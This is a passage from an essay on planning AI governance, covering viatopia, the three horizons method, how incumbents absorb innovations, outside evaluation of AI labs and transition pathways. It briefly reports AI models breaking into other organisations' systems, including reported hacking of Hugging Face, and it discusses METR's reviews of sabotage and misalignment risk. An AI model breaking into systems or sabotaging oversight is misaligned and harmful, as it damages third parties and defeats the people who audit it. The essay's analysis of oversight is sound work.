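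His provisional list has ten conditions. Half would help a society whatever it wanted, such as material abundance, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. The rest would help it steer, such as keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

As principles, MacAskill's ten conditions are admirably general, but most would fail the test of necessity. A condition can be useful for every goal without being required for any of them. For example, a society could probably reflect well on its future without becoming richer first. Sufficiency is hard even to assess when nobody knows what the final goal is, and a society might meet all ten conditions, deliberate carefully and still choose badly. MacAskill offers the list as an illustration, not a definition, so it would be unfair to judge it as finished.

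The larger problem for a planner is that the conditions are not concrete. Wanting better arguments to win out over time does little to help an AI company decide whether to release a model next month. The conditions also overlap, since avoiding war is one way to lower catastrophic risk, and they can conflict. MacAskill criticises piecemeal problem-solving because it cannot settle whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his own list includes both abundance and low risk, so it does not settle the choice either. He could reply that viatopia gives priority to whatever keeps society able to steer, and that a delay is easier to recover from than a catastrophe. This ranking is reasonable, but the delay would be irreversible for people who die waiting for the cure.

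Viatopia may work better as a shared aspiration. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charbel Raphael likes it as a common direction that motivates people without dictating the destination, but warns that shared values usually come from history rather than design.

### Does AI have physical limits to build on?

The Natural Step's environmental conditions are strong because they rest on a physical fact. Metals do not disappear, so if more metal enters nature than leaves it, the concentration rises regardless of what people believe.

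Computation looks like the closest equivalent to carbon for AI, since it needs chips and electricity that regulators can count. Governments can therefore control it, but it doesn't measure harm. A given amount of computation can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, whereas burning a tonne of carbon always produces the same amount of carbon dioxide.

A planner could instead follow Robèrt's method and look for a mechanism by which people would lose control. One candidate is that AI systems make important decisions faster than anyone can check them. If AI agents make 1,000 such decisions a day and staff can review 400, the number of unchecked decisions grows by 600 a day. Adding "not" to this mechanism gives the condition that, in a society that controls its AI, the number of unchecked important decisions does not systematically increase. An official could apply this condition to a hospital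 or a tax office. It has the same form as the environmental conditions, but no law of nature fixes the rate of checking. Staff could use other AI systems to review the remaining 600 decisions, and whether that counts as checking depends on how far people should trust those systems. Conditions for AI are therefore closer to The Natural Step's social condition, which its developers had to rebuild, and planners should expect to revise them too.

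The lack of a physical limit also gives AI developers less reason to comply. Robèrt and colleagues describe society as moving into a narrowing funnel. As resources become scarcer and pollution builds up, companies with unsustainable practices face rising costs for materials, waste and insurance, so a company can gain by changing early even if its competitors do not. An AI developer that holds back has no such assurance, because its rivals may take its customers. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would create a similar pressure by law. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for the harm they cause, while those who built more limited systems would have some protection from that liability. A legislature would have to pass such a law and keep it in force while developers lobbied against it.

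## How does a three horizons exercise work, and where did it come from?

Three horizons began as advice to companies on how to keep growing. McKinsey consultants Mehrdad Baghai, Stephen Coley and David White published it in their 1999 book *The Alchemy of Growth*. Futures researchers later kept the three curves but changed what they stood for. Both versions are still used under the same name, and people who apply the method to AI often confuse them.

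### The corporate model

Mature companies often stop growing because their managers concentrate on what already sells. The consultants proposed managing three sets of businesses at once. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*, horizon one contains the core businesses that bring in most of the profit. Horizon two contains newer ventures that could earn a lot later but need heavy investment now. Horizon three contains early bets, such as research projects, pilot programmes and small stakes in other firms.

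The corporate diagram plots growth in value against time. The time axis shows how businesses move over the years from horizon three to two and then to one, though readers can easily mistake it for advice to deal with horizon three later. A car maker might sell petrol cars today (horizon one), be building up a line of electric cars (horizon two), and own a small share of a battery start-up (horizon three). If all goes well, electric cars become its next core business.

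### From a company to a society

Future Stewards, which now looks after the futures version of three horizons, traces it to Tony Hodgson, who developed the model's treatment of whole systems. Hodgson, Andrew Curry and Bill Sharpe then used it in a British government project on transport infrastructure, which reported in 2006. Curry and Hodgson set out the new version in the *Journal of Futures Studies* (2008), and Sharpe wrote a book about it in 2013. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) describes how facilitators run the exercise.

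In this version, each curve stands for a pattern in how people do things, such as travel or earn a living. The first pattern declines because it no longer fits its surroundings. Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, compare this to a species adapted to a particular climate, which may stop thriving when the climate changes even though the species has not.

The third horizon is now a successor to the established pattern, and people disagree about what it should be. The car maker's shareholders can all welcome electric cars as the next core business. But a group that hopes for a city with few private cars might classify the same cars as H2-, because they would keep people driving.

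### Reading the diagram

The horizontal axis is still time, but the vertical axis now shows how prevalent each pattern is relative to the others. The H1 curve starts high and falls, the H3 curve starts near zero and rises, and the H2 curve rises and then falls in between. All three are present from the start, so part of the hoped-for future already exists somewhere.

Buckton, Everson and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing, implementing and embedding transformation-focused evaluation* that prevalence could mean a pattern's share of resources or of human activity, but they intend the scale only for rough comparison. The diagram therefore can't show the year in which H3 overtakes H1.

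Drawing the three horizons diagram means assuming that the present system is in decline. Sharpe and colleagues start the conversation from this assumption, so the exercise is a poor test of it, and a group needs a forecast to check it. If AI changes the tasks within most jobs but leaves the jobs in place, a group that begins with "employment no longer provides security" will plan to replace something that still works.

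### The five steps in a Scottish case

Sharpe and colleagues illustrate the method with a local authority in Scotland that was preparing for the Curriculum for Excellence, a national reform intended as a radical break with existing teaching. The authority had to work out how to make the change while continuing to teach children. The facilitators supplied some prompts about how education might change, and the participants added their own ideas in five steps:

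1. Examine present concerns. Participants describe where the established pattern is losing its fit. In Scotland, adaptive software and digital delivery had opened up new ways for each child to learn, so the group had to rethink the roles of the teacher, the classroom and the school.
2. Explore future aspirations. They describe the successor they hope for. This group wanted closer links between school and home, teachers who were also learners, and children who took more responsibility for their own learning.
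3. Find inspiring practice in the present. They look for places where people already work in the hoped-for way. The group considered local examples and school systems around the world.
4. List the innovations in play. They identify what people are trying out between the old pattern and the new one. The group found many new providers of digital platforms, including massive open online courses.
5. Choose what to keep. They decide which features of the old system should survive in the new one.

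The second and third steps usually merge. Facilitators then typically add a discussion of trade-offs, which innovations might sustain the old system, and what the participants will do.

The group discusses H2 last, although it comes second on the diagram. Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026), a workshop guide, likewise has participants describe an ideal future before they "turn back" to the second horizon. People who go straight from today's problems to today's innovations tend to pick whatever repairs the present system. A school that starts by choosing software may ask which program raises test scores. If it has first decided that children should direct more of their own learning, it will also ask how much choice each program gives them.

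The third step is the most distinctive. H3Uni's *Three Horizons* calls its examples "pockets of the future in the present". They show that an arrangement can work somewhere, which a vision can't show. But many fringe practices never become mainstream, and Sharpe and colleagues accept that people often recognise a transformation only after it has happened.

Curry is now using AI for a similar search. *Putting The Fizz into Transformative Futures* (Curry, 2026) describes a tool that scans for "seeds", early signs of unusual behaviour, and writes fragments of a future in which they have become dominant. In a test on digital technology, it produced monthly "Brownout Drills" for backup systems that ran on paper chits and old mainframe software. Curry finds that the tool draws on a wider range of ideas than a group of people would, but the group still has to judge which seeds could grow.

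### Managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries

Each horizon also stands for an outlook that people can have today. The manager keeps the present system running, the entrepreneur seizes opportunities, and the visionary steers toward an imagined future. Sharpe and colleagues collected phrases that people with each outlook used about the others in real sessions. Managers called visionaries "fanciful and irrelevant", entrepreneurs called managers dinosaurs, and visionaries complained that entrepreneurs were misusing their vision.

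The facilitator tries to get each person to use all three outlooks. Some people need to keep the present system going so that there are resources to build its successor, and others need to work on that successor because the present system will eventually fail. In a commission on rural communities in Britain and Ireland, members whom others had typecast as belonging to one horizon had useful ideas about the other two. The facilitators report that this resolved many earlier disagreements.

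They also use "dilemma thinking" when participants start to treat the old system as all bad and the new one as all good. Participants take one value from each system, put each on its own axis, and look for policies that serve both. In the office-worker example, one axis might be employers' freedom to reorganise work and the other the security of workers' incomes. Wage insurance could make incomes more secure without stopping employers from automating.

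A better conversation does not remove a conflict of interest, so an employer who would save money by automating still has that incentive after hearing the union's point of view. Sharpe and colleagues claim only that the exercise helps people find their disagreements and see who else needs to take part. In the transport project, for example, participants realized that an entrepreneur could pioneer electric cars but could not provide the infrastructure the cars needed, while a minister could change policy but might need support from industry and campaigners.

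### Sorting H2+ from H2-

The transport project also shows how a group decides whether an innovation helps the successor (H2+) or sustains the established pattern (H2-). Participants looked up to 50 years ahead and wanted a transport system with far lower emissions. They classed faster and more efficient transport as H2- because it would relieve some problems in the short term but encourage people to travel more, raising emissions later. Linking transport services to new urban planning, with more walking and cycling, could gradually reduce the need for motor travel, so they classed it as H2+.

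These labels depend on the chosen future. A group that wanted cheap, fast travel for everyone might have reversed them. Sharpe and colleagues also say that an H2- innovation is not necessarily a mistake, because people may need the relief it brings.

The labels are predictions too, and people can reasonably dispute them. Rousseau's *The Future of Work in Three Horizons* classes the four-day week as H2- because it reinforces the present system of work, and remote-first organisations whose staff work at different times as H2+. But a four-day week might accustom people to depending less on their jobs, and a remote-first company might use remote work to hire wherever wages are lowest. To settle such disputes, the group needs to explain how the present system captures new practices.

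### How it differs from a backcast

A three horizons group asks what already exists that could grow into the desired future, instead of working back from that future. For example, if the group wants an independent body that can stop the release of an unsafe AI model, it looks for something that could grow into that body, rather than starting with the body and working out the steps that lead to it.

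In a three horizons exercise, H1 might be the practice of letting developers decide when a model is safe enough to release. Medicines regulators would be a pocket of the future, since they can already keep a product off the market until its maker shows it is safe. A voluntary testing agreement between developers and a government would belong in H2. It would be H2+ if the testers built staff and methods that a later law could use, and H2- if developers cited the agreement as proof that no law was needed.

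This exposes a conflict that the backcast left out. But the exercise includes no durations, so it could not have produced the backcast's deadline for starting work on the legislation.

The lack of dates is deliberate. Sharpe and colleagues think that roadmaps, which set out step-by-step progress toward agreed goals, work best when the people involved can control most of the uncertainty, as the semiconductor industry did for decades. They designed three horizons for less predictable problems. IEAC, an academy of evaluators that began a three horizons project in 2024, considers the method relevant when people have some power to change things but the future is very uncertain. The disadvantage is that a group without dates cannot tell when it has fallen behind.

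A planner can use both methods, first mapping the horizons to find promising innovations and likely opponents, then backcasting to put the steps in order. Some scenario planners already combine three horizons with scenarios. They told Sharpe and colleagues that three horizons helps them define the problem at the start of a project and shape action at the end, and that they use scenarios in between to explore the uncertainties.

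### Does fast disruption break the model?

In *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model* (2019), Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about innovation, objected that organisations can now deliver disruptive ideas as quickly as ordinary ones. Some organisations had defined horizon one as work they could deliver in 3 to 12 months, horizon two as work 24 to 36 months away, and horizon three as work 36 to 72 months away. Blank thought this had made sense when a disruptive product took years of research and engineering. But Uber disrupted the taxi business by combining existing phones and drivers with a new business model. A taxi company that expected disruption in three to six years would have responded too late.

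Baghai, one of the model's creators, replied in the comments that they had designed it to manage growth, not innovation, and had never set fixed timings for the horizons. Some forestry companies put horizon three 10 to 20 years away, while semiconductor companies put it at 18 months. Blank accepted this but pointed out that users had come to attach timings anyway.

Another commenter gave the example of a drug company that might take five to seven years to develop a biosimilar, a close copy of an existing biological medicine, but only two or three years to develop a digital product that could disrupt its business. The digital product belongs in horizon three if the company sorts projects by novelty, but the biosimilar is further away if it sorts them by time. Baghai would sort both by when they bring in revenue, which is consistent but means that horizon three is not a list of disruptive ideas.

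Blank's objection therefore applies more to the corporate model as many companies use it than to the model its creators describe. It mostly doesn't apply to the futures version, where H3 means a different pattern, even if that pattern takes over in two years. However, a fast transition leaves less time to try out H2 innovations and notice which ones the old system is absorbing. The Scottish authority could plan for a transition period in its schools, but a labour ministry facing rapid automation might have to choose a policy before any pilot had finished.

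### Three horizons work on AI

Recent work on AI often again treats the horizons as periods of time. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) sort the risks of AI in medicine into near-term (H1), transitional (H2) and longer-term (H3). A model whose accuracy slips unnoticed as the patient population changes is a risk in H1 and H2. A system that carries out several steps of triage with little human review is a risk in H2 and H3.

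A hospital could use this framework to decide which safeguards to require. Every system would need validation, monitoring, a human fallback and someone with authority to suspend it. Systems in the later horizons would also need limits on their autonomy and a way for patients to reach a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues present the framework as a way to structure analysis, not as a validated tool.

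But their H3 is a set of conditions to prepare for, not a chosen successor, and they do not sort innovations into H2+ and H2-. A hospital could complete the review without asking what kind of care its patients want. Blank's objection also partly applies here, because managers may postpone planning for anything labelled "longer-term". Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by classifying each system according to how common it is, how closely people supervise it, how well existing rules fit it and how easily its risks can be observed, so a highly autonomous product could go into H3 on the day it arrives.

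*Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* mixes the versions more openly. It cites Curry and Hodgson for its approach but labels H1 "now" and H3 "far future". The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies stays closer to the futures version. Its *H3 AI Lab* describes both kinds of H2 innovation, although the lab itself concentrates on H3. That focus suits an attempt to widen people's ideas about AI, but a planner looking for decision points has to spend more time on H2.

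Rousseau's map of work lists AI among the H3 signals, but the same AI system could strengthen H1 by helping an employer monitor office workers more closely, or support H3 by helping an agency pay displaced workers promptly. A group will learn more by placing particular uses of AI on the diagram than by placing AI there as a whole.

### How good is the evidence?

Sharpe and colleagues draw on about 180 uses of three horizons and have trained 135 people in it. They say they are not testing its effectiveness and offer their conclusions as propositions for others to examine. Their experience is a good guide to running a session, but it is weak evidence that the sessions work, because the facilitators helped develop the method and had no comparison groups.

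Later studies show that organisations use the results. In North Yorkshire, in northern England, three full-day workshops in 2023 helped identify seven areas of action for the council's food strategy, including affordable, nutritious food for everyone. Buckton and colleagues do not show that the council would have chosen differently without the workshops. They also warn that three horizons is not a theory of change (an account of how particular actions will produce the intended results). Its users, they add, may overlook other explanations of how change happens.

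Reed, Kopansky and colleagues (2025) set out to both apply and evaluate the method in *Transforming tropical peatland governance to manage climate risks using the Three Horizons method*. They held workshops in Peru, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Republic of Congo. In Indonesia they could not get a research permit in time, so they held structured discussions with businesses and policy-makers instead. Two themes emerged in all four countries: giving communities more power, and paying people to protect what peatlands provide, such as carbon storage. The method may have contributed little to these themes, since they emerged in Indonesia without a three horizons workshop.

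Ioan Fazey, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the North Yorkshire and peatland studies, so these studies are not independent of the method's developers either.

A survey before and after a workshop would at least show whether participants' thinking had changed. Armanto, in *Futures participation as anticipatory practice*, used one to study two futures workshops for Finnish farmers and others in agriculture, and notes that researchers know little about whether such workshops empower people to act. To test whether three horizons works better than ordinary planning, researchers would need to assign groups to one or the other at random and compare the conflicts and decision points they find. The University of York already teaches the method to 150 to 175 undergraduates, who use it to plan changes to their city, so a class there would be large enough for a first trial.

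## How do existing systems absorb innovations meant to replace them?

A group defending an H2- label has to explain who would capture the innovation and how. According to the International Futures Forum's *Three Horizons Model*, incumbents can crush an innovation or co-opt it to prolong the system they run. Co-opting is harder to notice because the innovation seems to be succeeding.

### Solar panels

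Sharpe and colleagues give the example of rooftop solar panels, which let households produce electricity as well as buy it. This could weaken the large companies that dominate the market. Sharpe and colleagues left open whether that would happen, and energy companies have had several ways to prevent it.

One way is to buy the rival, which works best when nobody else can make the product. The American oil company ARCO bought a pioneering solar manufacturer in 1977, and BP was for a time one of the world's largest solar panel makers before it left the business in 2011. Neither company stopped solar power, because manufacturers elsewhere kept expanding.

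Companies can also influence the rules. In December 2015, following a proposal by the utility NV Energy, Nevada's regulator raised the fixed charges on households with solar panels and cut what they earned for electricity they sent to the grid. At first, the change applied even to people who had already paid for their panels. Large installers stopped selling in the state, and in 2017 legislators restored most of the payment.

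The utility argued, reasonably, that households with panels still needed its wires at night, and that if they paid less for the wires, their neighbours would have to pay more. But this dependence also gave the utility power over those households, since it could seek new terms after they had bought their panels.

Finally, a company can adopt an innovation's technique without its purpose. Large solar farms, which mostly sell to utilities, make up well over half of American solar capacity. Their panels produce the same clean electricity as rooftop panels, but the households they supply remain ordinary customers.

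Sharpe and colleagues take part of their account of power from Frank Geels, who studies technological transitions. In a 2014 article on British electricity, Geels described how coal, gas and nuclear companies resisted change by lobbying ministers, promoting ideas such as "clean coal" and improving their existing technology, helped by a style of government that already favoured them. He concluded that their resistance was cancelling out the gains from renewable energy, so governments also had to weaken the old industries directly.

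Coal then supplied about a third of Britain's electricity, and ten years later it supplied none. A carbon tax and pollution limits helped to close the power stations, which supports Geels's advice. But the companies' resistance did not mean that coal would survive.

### Organic food

Many Americans who took up organic farming in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to replace industrial agriculture. They avoided synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and they also wanted small farms, varied crops and direct sales to local customers. In 1990 Congress called for a national organic standard, which came into force in 2002. The standard mainly covers the substances and methods a farmer may use, and doesn't limit the size of a farm or the distance its food travels. A large grower could therefore swap banned inputs for approved ones and keep much of its old system.

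Food companies also bought pioneering organic companies. General Mills acquired the owner of Cascadian Farm, which had begun as a small farm in Washington State, and the milk processor Dean Foods took over Horizon Organic. In *Agrarian Dreams* (2004), the geographer Julie Guthman found that organic growers in California had come to reproduce much of the agriculture they were supposed to replace. She partly blamed land prices, which reflected what an intensive grower could earn from the land. Organic growers had to farm intensively too in order to afford it, an example of how capture can happen without anyone planning it.

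The organic movement won some of its fights. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture proposed rules that could have allowed genetically modified crops, irradiation and sewage sludge in organic farming. More than 275,000 people sent comments, and the department dropped all three. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower, won a ruling that the 1990 law did not allow synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled organic. But companies would have had to change their recipes, so their trade association lobbied Congress, which amended the law the same year.

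### What to look for

These cases suggest that a three horizons group should ask who funds an innovation, which parties can block the others, and what happens when the innovation requires the incumbent to give something up.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who pays an auditor. Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect.

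The power to stop someone is harder to assess because it may fail when used. Harvey sued the government and won, but the companies had enough influence to get the law changed. Cost is the most revealing of the three, because a food company can sincerely support organic standards for years if they never require it to give up a profitable product.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as an alternative to commercial AI research. Their announcement described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". If H1 is developing AI for profit and H3 is developing it for everyone's benefit, OpenAI began as a pocket of the future.

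OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, soon needed more computing power than donors would pay for. They gave it roughly $130 million, although the founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power.

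OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board may have handled the dismissal badly, and it did not say that it was protecting the public from a dangerous product. But the episode showed that its legal control depended on people who could leave to work elsewhere.

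In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. At the time of the change, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, though at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also kept a safety committee under the foundation that can halt model releases.

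On the H2- reading, OpenAI was founded to escape the pressure for profit but now has shareholders who expect one. Each step made the next more likely, because larger models needed more money and investors wanted better terms. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report, executives had pushed for faster testing. Capture would explain this behaviour, but a nonprofit in a hurry could have made the same mistake.

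On the H2+ reading, a laboratory that relied on donations would have fallen behind and influenced nobody. In October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion, the foundation's share was worth about $130 billion, a thousand times what donors had given. The foundation can spend that money on public purposes, and it has legal powers that shareholders in an ordinary company would not accept.

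The H2- reading fits better when judged against the founders' original aim, because they wanted to remove the need for financial return and OpenAI has restored it. The H2+ reading depends on powers that the foundation has not yet had to use against OpenAI's investors. If the foundation's safety committee blocked a profitable model and the decision held, that would be strong evidence for the H2+ reading.

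### Outside evaluation of AI models

Like the voluntary testing agreement described earlier, outside evaluation could prepare the way for a regulator or give developers an argument against one.

Companies have promised outside evaluation before. In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced in 2023, seven companies agreed to safety testing, partly by independent experts. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

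In early December the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

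The auditors can follow the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or oversight, together with an outside review by METR. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that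 the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR's terms have also changed. *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators staff-level access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) describes an arrangement that began in October, under which METR staff work inside Anthropic with its equipment. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | Who controls publication |
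|---|---|---|
| October review (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's own internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| November review (METR) | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff inside Anthropic (Akinai) | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis |
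| Auditors under the Accord (Mascellino) | Whatever the company and its auditor agree | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |

METR's record is the best evidence for the H2+ reading. Outside review can be useful even before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while preparing material for METR, the company found transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

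The argument in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, supports classifying METR's oversight of Anthropic as H2-. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR deserves credit for disclosing the social ties, but they still exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

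The Accord's auditors may be weaker still. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories did not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them.

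Companies may also use the Accord to avoid a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes, and notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The task force that agreed the December dates with the companies also reportedly aims to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation': Report*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The donation shows that a leader of one signatory has a stake in the politics around the Accord, though not that he shaped it.

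Companies that influence rules do not always ask for weaker ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but would have overridden many state laws. Strict rules can also protect incumbents. O'Brien and Miller reported in 2023 that some experts and smaller companies feared this, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could more easily afford to comply than their rivals could. A thorough, expensive audit could therefore make AI safer while making the largest developers harder to replace.

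METR's funding looks better than that of the Accord's auditors. METR relies on donations and has traditionally not taken money from AI companies for its evaluations, whereas the auditors will work for the companies they assess, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Neither METR nor the auditors appear able to stop a release, because that decision stays with the developer. Anthropic has let METR publish criticism that could embarrass the company as it prepares to sell shares to the public, but delaying a profitable model because METR objected would be a far greater sacrifice.

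### Can anyone recognise capture in advance?

Public information in 2019 gave mixed signs of whether OpenAI would be captured. Its money would come from investors and its computing from Microsoft, which pointed to capture, but the nonprofit's board had the final say, which pointed the other way. It was not clear until 2023 which mattered more.

Incumbent funding is therefore an early but unreliable sign of whether an innovation will be absorbed, because most innovations need money and incumbents have most of it. Whether the innovation costs the incumbent something is a more reliable sign, but by the time it does, other people may already depend on the arrangement. The signs are also easy to read for anyone who already knows how OpenAI or organic food turned out, so a fair test would ask people to label innovations now and compare the labels with what happens over the next few years.

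The Accord is a good candidate because so little about it has settled. A planner could write down today what would count as evidence for each reading:

- **H2+:** an auditor publishes a finding that its client disputes, and the company fixes the problem or delays a model. Legislators later give auditors legal powers, with funding that the companies do not control.
- **H2-:** companies choose auditors who helped design their controls, keep the reports private, and cite the audits when they oppose a bill.

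If neither has happened by the end of 2027, she should not assume that the audits are working. Auditors may have found nothing because there was nothing to find, or because their contracts kept them from looking in the right places. She can reduce that uncertainty by asking the companies, before the auditors start, to publish what the auditors may examine and what the company will do if a control fails. Asking takes little effort, and a refusal would give her an early reason to doubt that company's audit.

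She has also found a decision point for legislators, who can require independent audits while the companies are still choosing auditors or wait until the companies have settled into arrangements they will want to defend.

### When absorption is a success

Organic food shows why H2- is not always a criticism. Americans bought about $1 billion of organic products in 1990 and about $70 billion in 2024. Small farms selling at local markets could not have supplied that much, and large growers who went organic for the money still must avoid most synthetic pesticides. Someone who mainly wanted less pesticide in food can reasonably call this progress. But organic farms cover less than 1 percent of American farmland, so most of the old system remains even by that measure.

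Outside evaluation has spread in a similar way. METR's October 2025 review covered one company's report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A weak practice in six companies may prevent more harm than a strong one in a single company, and it may also train the people a future regulator would need. But "audited" could come to mean so little that a stricter evaluator can no longer stand out.

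A more basic objection is that the labels depend on which future the group prefers, as they did in the transport project. A large solar farm is H2+ for someone who wants clean electricity, but H2- for someone who wants households to own the supply. A person who wants developers to keep control of their models, but with better information, may think the Accord provides most of what is needed.

This makes the labels relative but not arbitrary. People who disagree about the goal can still agree that Nevada cut payments to households with panels, or that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR. They can also judge an innovation by the purpose its founders announced, and OpenAI's later structure departs from the purpose in its 2015 statement. The signatories of the Accord left their purpose more open, agreeing that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law but not committing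 to support such a law. Until they do, a group that wants a regulator and a group that wants to avoid one can both think the same audit helps them.

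## What does the multi-level perspective explain, and does advanced AI fit it?

Anyone who labels an innovation H2+ or H2- is guessing how a whole system will change, so a theory of such changes is useful. Transition researchers rely heavily on the multi-level perspective, which explains large technological transitions as the result of interactions between niches, regimes and landscape. Frank Geels developed the framework largely from historical cases that ran for decades.

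### From horses to cars

A regime is the set of dominant rules and technologies in a field such as transport. In *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, Geels and Schot (2007) say it includes the regulations, the engineers' habits, the money already invested in machines and the way people have arranged their lives around them. These all keep the field moving in its current direction. A niche is a protected space where small groups, often outsiders, develop something that could not yet survive in the ordinary market. The landscape is the wider conditions that nobody in the field can change quickly, such as the climate, a war or a jump in the price of oil.

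In a transition, landscape changes put the regime under pressure, the regime weakens, and people in a niche have an alternative ready. Geels's study of the American shift from horse-drawn carriages to cars (1860–1930) shows how untidy this process can be.

In the late nineteenth century, horse-tram companies kept thousands of horses and complained about the cost. Cities were spreading, so many journeys had become too long for horses, and a hygiene movement had made people worry about dung in the streets. Electric trams took over first. In 1890 horses powered 70 percent of American street railways and electricity 16 percent, but by 1902 electricity powered 97 percent. The horse-tram companies supported the change, a sign that they had lost confidence in their own system.

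Cars developed in niches during the same years. Electric cars served as taxis and carried wealthy people through parks, while petrol cars appealed to racers and tourists. In 1900 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Five years later, petrol sales had risen twentyfold to 18,699, and sales of the other two had fallen slightly. Ford's Model T set a standard design in 1908, and mass production cut its price from $850 to $360 by 1916. Tram ridership began to fall in the mid-1920s.

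The car replaced the tram, which had replaced the horse. A planner in 1902 would have said that trams were replacing horses, and would have been right for about twenty years. She would have had little reason to predict the rise of petrol cars, which in 1900 had sold worst of the three types of car.

### Four pathways

Critics complained that early versions of the theory made every transition look like the rise of a niche. Geels and Johan Schot responded by using two variables to distinguish four pathways.

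One is timing, or whether a niche innovation is ready when the landscape pressure arrives. They suggest four signs of readiness: its developers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organisations support it, its price and performance have improved and people expect further improvement, and it has more than 5 percent of the market. The 5 percent figure comes from research on how innovations spread, which suggests that adoption can become self-sustaining between 5 and 20 percent.

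The other variable is how the levels interact. Landscape changes can reinforce or disrupt a regime. A niche innovation can compete with the regime or be symbiotic, meaning incumbents can add it to what they already do. Without outside pressure, the regime reproduces itself, even if radical alternatives exist.

| Pathway | Landscape pressure | Niche innovation | Incumbents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
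| Transformation | Moderate | Not ready to take over, though parts may be useful | Survive by changing direction | Dutch cities move from cesspools to sewers |
| Reconfiguration | Present, but not the main driver | Symbiotic, adopted piece by piece | Mostly survive in a restructured system | American factories move to mass production |
| Technological substitution | Strong | Ready and competing | Defend themselves and often fail | British shipping moves from sail to steam |
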